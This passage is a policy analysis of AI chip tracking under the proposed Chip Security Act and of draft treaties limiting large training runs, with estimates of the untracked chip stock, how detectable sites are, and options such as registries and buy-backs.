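The June text improves on the 2025 draft by requiring a company that certifies its chips to control their repair and disposal too. The earlier draft mentioned only control and operation. Under the newer wording, a company could not hand its chips to a scrap dealer and still certify that it could account for them. Repairs also need good records. The key is in the processor, so a replacement processor has a different identity from the one the server expects. Unless someone updates the record, the discarded processor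 will look like a missing one.

Timed checks also depend on software that somebody has to maintain. In 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100 from new versions of its main programming software, eight years after the chip's release. On the same schedule, the H100 would lose this support in 2030, when many H100s will probably still be running. If someone then found a flaw in the signing software, Nvidia might not repair it. The June text sets no minimum period for keeping a check secure. Commerce could set one in its rule, or require audits once support ends.

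A chip without power can't respond to a location check, so a server would get no reply from the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong. Someone has to count chips in a warehouse in person. Broken, disconnected and smuggled chips can all fail to respond in the same way. At the fault rate in Meta's training of Llama 3, 100,000 chips would have about 25 faults a day. BIS should therefore allow time for repairs and investigate when chips don't respond for a long time, especially when many at one site stop responding together.

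### How long turnover would take

If the act becomes law this month, location checks will be compulsory from the end of 2027. The act will not cover most chips sold before then, and how soon newer chips outnumber them depends on sales.

JPMorgan's shipment estimates, 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 and 23.3 million in 2027, imply growth of about 52% a year. If sales grew at the same rate in earlier years, the number sold by the end of 2027 will be:

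23.3 million ÷ (1 − 1/1.52) = 68 million

The same formula works for computing power. With the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found, total computing power at the end of 2027 would be 1.67 times the amount sold that year. The table shows how long it would then take for chips with checks to make up half of the total, assuming that no chips are retired, exports grow in line with world sales, and few older chips gain a check through resale.

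| Sales after 2027 | Half of all chips | Half of all computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing at the recent rate | 1.6 years | 8 months |
| Stay at the 2027 level | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Fall to half the 2027 level | 5.8 years | 3.3 years |

Most of the computing power abroad would therefore come under the act in 2028 or 2029, unless sales fell sharply. Retiring older chips would bring the date forward a little. The figures are rough because JPMorgan's estimate includes chips that never leave the United States, but even large errors would move the date by only a year or two.

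With sales growing this fast, a delay lets many chips be exported without checks. About a third of the 68 million chips will be sold in 2027, while Commerce is writing its rule. Under the original 180-day deadline, checks would have applied to roughly the second half of that year's exports, or up to 12 million chips if all of them went abroad. A year's notice also gives buyers who dislike the checks time to order early.

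The last unchecked chips would take much longer to go out of use. If chips work for six years, those sold in 2027 will last until the end of 2033, and if they work for ten, until 2037. The remaining unchecked chips would be a small share of the world's computing power by then, but they would include most of the chips that have passed through several owners, as well as those that smugglers took to China before the checks began.

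BIS could shorten the wait by requiring foreign buyers to enrol their old chips before they get a licence for new ones. Nvidia's reported condition for partner status in Southeast Asia works similarly. Neither requirement would affect an owner who doesn't plan to buy from Nvidia again.

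## Proposed treaties and the stock of older chips

The Chip Security Act would leave many old chips unchecked for as long as they work. A treaty that banned large training runs would have to cover old chips too, because someone could use enough of them together for a banned run. Researchers have drafted several such treaties, and most depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are, including those sold before anyone tracked them.

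### What the main draft would limit

One of the most detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building AI far more capable than people until someone can do it safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt this work, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

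The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and less than the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 before it started. For further training of models that predate the treaty, the ban would start at 10^23.

The draft also requires any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared site, where inspectors can enter and watch the chips that could be used to break these bans. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network.

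By speed alone, 16 H100s equal about 127 V100s, 51 A100s or 7 B200s. But older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them can reach the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes before it matches the speed of 16 H100s. The table shows the largest group that an owner could keep unmonitored, and how long that group would take to reach each training threshold at 40% of its top 16-bit speed. It uses the 16-gigabyte V100 and the 80-gigabyte A100.

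| Chip | Allowed by speed | Allowed by memory | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 126 | 80 | 29 days | 8 years |
| A100 | 50 | 16 | 58 days | 16 years |
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| H200 | 16 | 9 | 33 days | 9 years |
| B200 | 7 | 7 | 18 days | 5 years |

For the H100s, the calculation is:

16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

At that speed, 10^22 operations take 18 days and 10^24 take five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of top speed, which gives 7.3 days and two years. On either set of assumptions, an unmonitored owner could complete a run that needs approval but would struggle to complete a banned one.

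The ban on further training has a lower limit and is easier to break. The same 16 H100s would reach 10^23 operations in six months, or in 73 days on the drafters' assumptions. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and released many of them for anyone to download. An owner of 16 H100s could therefore train one of these released models beyond the permitted amount without a monitored cluster.

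The draft is also unclear about the newest chips because it defines an H100-equivalent both by 16-bit speed and by TPP, the score used in American export controls. The two measures agree for the H100 but not for Rubin. An owner could keep three Rubins unmonitored by 16-bit speed, but only one by TPP.

### Limits in rival proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft with three other proposals that set numerical limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table adds to this comparison the number of H100s that would reach each speed limit at 16-bit precision.

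| Proposal | Bans training above, FLOP | Bans clusters above | Licenses or monitors training above, FLOP | Licenses or monitors clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | – | 10^22 | 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,100 H100s) | 10^25 | 10^17 FLOP/s (101 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^20 FLOP/s (101,000 H100s) | 10^25 | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,010 H100s) |

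The proposed thresholds for banning training runs differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. The proposals also leave different margins between their limits on total computation and their limits on computing speed. Running at 40% of its top speed, an unlicensed cluster just below the speed limit in *Keep the Future Human* could reach 10^25 operations in about ten months, while one just below the limit in *A Narrow Path* would need eight years. The stricter speed limit gives inspectors more time to notice an illegal run, but requires them to find clusters a tenth of the size.

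### New chips and chips already sold

A government that wants to track new chips has to watch only a few factories. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and follow it to a monitored site, and governments could halt production if that failed.

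Once companies have sold the chips, no such bottleneck remains. The coalition would have to rely on owners' declarations and then search for any chips the owners left out. Sales records help identify the first buyer, but the chips may since have changed hands, crossed borders or gone into storage.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world total of 20.2 million at the end of 2025. They call these chips, but the figure comes from Epoch AI and almost certainly counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, which also implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases the unit on 8-bit speed. A million H100-equivalents could therefore be about 3.2 million A100s or 440,000 B200s, so inspectors would have far more physical chips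 to find if the missing ones were old.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI could identify | 15.7 |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.1 |
| Others, known and unknown | 3.4 |
| Total | 20.2 |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A treaty could therefore cover most of it by applying to these five American companies.

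The remaining 4.5 million would be harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of it, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. This figure is a judgement, and the true number could be several times higher or lower. Epoch AI doesn't break down the "Other" group or try to count smuggled chips. Nvidia sold the smuggled chips to somebody, so they are probably in the total but under the wrong owner. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

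Epoch AI's ownership data begin in 2022, so they leave out the V100s and most of the A100s sold before then. This hardly changes the total computing power, because companies bought far fewer chips in those years and each was slower. The omission matters more to an inspector, because the draft treaty also covers V100s.

### Finding a site by its size

Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the world's AI chips. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites.

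Large sites can be identified from space by their cooling equipment. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts, and removing that much heat takes cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because many more data centres use similar amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

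The table compares this with the time each site would need to break the 10^24 ban at 40% of its top 16-bit speed.

| H100s at the site | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Doubtful |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | Unlikely |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | No |

Sites with between 100 and 10,000 H100s therefore worry a treaty inspector most, because they have enough chips to break the ban within a year but possibly too few to be noticed. All three proposals that monitor or license clusters do so from a size below what satellites can reliably find. Inspectors would need sales records, interviews and whistleblowers to find the clusters in between.

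The 10-megawatt limit rests on thin evidence, a single test of software that picks out data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

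More efficient chips make the search harder, because a site with the same computing speed needs less power. If the rest of the site's power use scales with that of its chips, matching the 16-bit speed of 10,000 H100s would take about 34 megawatts with V100s, 18 with A100s and just over 6 with B200s or Rubins. Rubins using 8-bit arithmetic could reach the same speed with about 3 megawatts. Old chips are the easiest to find for a given amount of computing, but their paperwork is also the most likely to be missing.

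Computing power per megawatt is growing fast enough to matter to a treaty. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten. Computing power per megawatt has therefore grown by about 43% a year. At that rate, computing power that needs 10 megawatts today would need only 5 in about two years.

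### Whether waiting solves the problem

If the coalition tracked every new chip, the untracked stock could only shrink after the treaty took effect, unless the coalition lost track of some chips. The table shows how many of a million untracked H100s would still work under two rates of loss. The lower rate is the yearly fault rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, which probably overstates permanent losses. The higher rate roughly matches an average chip lifespan of three years.

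| Years after the treaty | Left at 9% annual losses | Left at 30% annual losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 910,000 | 700,000 |
| 3 | 750,000 | 340,000 |
| 5 | 620,000 | 170,000 |
| 10 | 390,000 | 28,000 |

The untracked stock would soon look negligible as a share of the world's computing power. The world's total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so companies added about 13.5 million H100-equivalents that year. If they added the same amount every year for the next five years and retired nothing, the 620,000 untracked H100-equivalents still working would make up 0.7% of the total, compared with 5% at the start. But sales are still growing fast. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count.

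Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and they are right about a ban. Even at the higher rate of loss, the 170,000 remaining chips could fill 170 sites of 1,000 H100s, and each site could complete a banned run in a month. The unmonitored share of chips matters more for a treaty meant only to keep any one country from gaining a large lead.

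Better algorithms would also make the surviving chips more useful. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, which is one of the lower estimates, then after five years 170,000 H100s could produce models that would have taken about 41 million at the start. About 67% of the chips would have to fail each year to cancel this improvement. The coalition would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years to keep it equally protective. In the third year, the limit would fall below a single chip.

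That is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods. If those restrictions slowed progress to about 10% a year, losing 9% of the untracked stock each year would cancel it, and faster losses would make the stock less dangerous over time. Waiting can therefore help after a treaty takes effect, but only if governments can stop most algorithmic progress. That would require policing the work of thousands of researchers, which may prove harder than finding the chips.

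Delaying a treaty would increase the untracked stock. If new capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year through 2026, the rate Epoch AI found, the world's total would reach roughly 54 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. If the same share were unaccounted for, the untracked stock would be 2.7 million instead of one million. A year's delay would add more untracked capacity than the original stock would lose in five years, even at the higher rate of loss.

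### How hard the spread of chips is to reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI argues for acting early. A ban works only if governments can find enough of the world's AI chips. Smuggled chips leave few records, lawful sales spread others among many small owners, and some countries may refuse inspections. Governments that expect a treaty might also stockpile chips or refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres. Once there are enough untracked chips for a large training run, adding more tracked ones does not help.

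Barnett suggests that such a spread "might be effectively irreversible", but elsewhere rates the failure to track existing chips as difficult to reverse, one step short of almost impossible. The milder rating seems more accurate. Chips need power and eventually break, and their owners can sell or surrender them, whereas nobody can withdraw a published algorithm. Barnett's better point is that governments may not notice when too many chips have spread, because they don't know how much computation a dangerous model will need.

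Older chips use more electricity for the same work, which a raw count of chips doesn't reflect, but the cost would hardly deter a government or a rich company. Reaching 10^24 operations on A100s takes about 2.2 million chip-hours at 40% of their top speed. If each chip draws a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, the electricity costs about $220,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The extra power use matters more than the cost because it makes the site easier to find.

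Linking old chips is a bigger obstacle, because an owner needs more of them and their connections are slower. Researchers have trained language models on Summit's V100s, but the larger one took only about 4 × 10^22 operations. That would have required approval under the draft treaty, but it is one twenty-fifth of the threshold for the ban. Fine-tuning an existing model or running many copies of it depends less on fast connections, so old chips remain more useful for these tasks than for training a large model from scratch.

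The objection about spare parts is the weakest of the three for now. An owner can take parts from dead servers to keep others running, and repair shops in China already do this. If an owner of 10,000 A100s used half of them for parts, the remaining 5,000 would still have the combined speed of almost 1,600 H100s. A shortage of parts would therefore shrink the untracked stock faster than one would expect from the failure rate, but it would take many years to make the stock harmless.

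Scher and colleagues sometimes assume a shorter chip life than the evidence supports. They would generally approve chip sales between treaty members but restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, partly because AI chips typically last "only a few years". However, A100s from 2020 are still in service. A country could join the treaty, buy large numbers of chips and then withdraw. If it lost 9% of them a year, it would still have more than 60% after five years.

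### Distributed training

The calculations so far treat each site as working alone. Distributed training lets several sites share a single run without the fast network that training normally needs. Each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so they exchange much less data.

Sixty groups of 16 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in a month if they could share a run with no loss of efficiency, while one group would take five years. Real runs would lose some efficiency, but *The Closing Window* notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for sharing runs. Those methods would also suit a scattered stock of old chips, since an owner would no longer need to gather them in one building.

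The draft treaty counts chips that work together as one cluster, even if they are at different sites. This rule is hard to enforce if nobody knows the sites exist. The memory limit is a partial safeguard because, with the simplest methods, each site has to hold a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model with 80 billion parameters. But training a model of that size on about two trillion tokens of text already takes 10^24 operations, and Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1. The memory limit therefore restricts model size more than total computation.

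Governments could lower the memory limit further or shrink the permitted clusters. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, or about 25 A100s by speed, although they already expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Barnett says that internet providers could look for the traffic that distributed training produces, but that a capable adversary might evade them. Ansari notes that software that recognises training from a data centre's activity becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several cloud companies. Each of these measures would intrude on more people who are doing nothing wrong.

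The draft would also restrict research into distributed methods that work outside monitored sites. That could slow improvement, but methods already published will remain available. For a treaty that starts several years from now, the safest assumption is that an untracked chip can contribute to a large training run from almost anywhere.

### Registries, buy-backs and destruction

Under the draft, each government would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Moving any chip would require two weeks' notice and the coalition's approval.

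The timetable looks unrealistic for small clusters. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth, and those above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years for the rest. A government could therefore miss the 120-day deadline without hiding anything, and its rivals would have trouble telling delay from cheating. The drafters also suggest separate deadlines for each cluster size, which would avoid this problem.

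The draft's register counts a broken or discarded chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and owners may not salvage or resell parts without permission. These rules close a gap in the disposal business, where a certificate may cover a server's drives but not its AI chips. Counting dead chips as working makes the register overstate a country's computing power, but this is safer than understating it, and owners can correct the error by handing in their dead chips.

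Owners will be more willing to give up or move their chips if they are paid. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips outright, or subsidise electricity for owners who move them to monitored sites. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. The drafters consider such payments most useful for clusters of about 16 to 100 H100s, which satellites can't find. If the US government seized chips, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation.

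At $30,000 each, a million H100s would cost $30 billion, a little over a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter. The same computing power in A100s would have cost about $11 billion at Chinese prices before they rose in June 2026, and up to $33 billion afterwards. A treaty that limited the supply of new chips would probably push these prices up again, so governments would save money by buying old chips before they announced the treaty. They would also have to start tracking new chips before buying old ones, because otherwise a generous price would help owners pay for untracked replacements.

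Payment would work best for companies, universities and dealers that own chips for ordinary reasons. It would do little to persuade a government that wants a secret reserve, or a smuggler's customer who fears prosecution. An amnesty might bring in some smuggled chips, but one government's promise would not protect the owner from prosecution by another.

Governments could begin some of this without a treaty. They could require owners to register large clusters, and they could pay disposal firms to record and destroy the AI chips they receive. The best time to start is before big cloud companies retire their Hopper chips, since buying a chip from a known owner is much easier than tracking it down after two or three resales.
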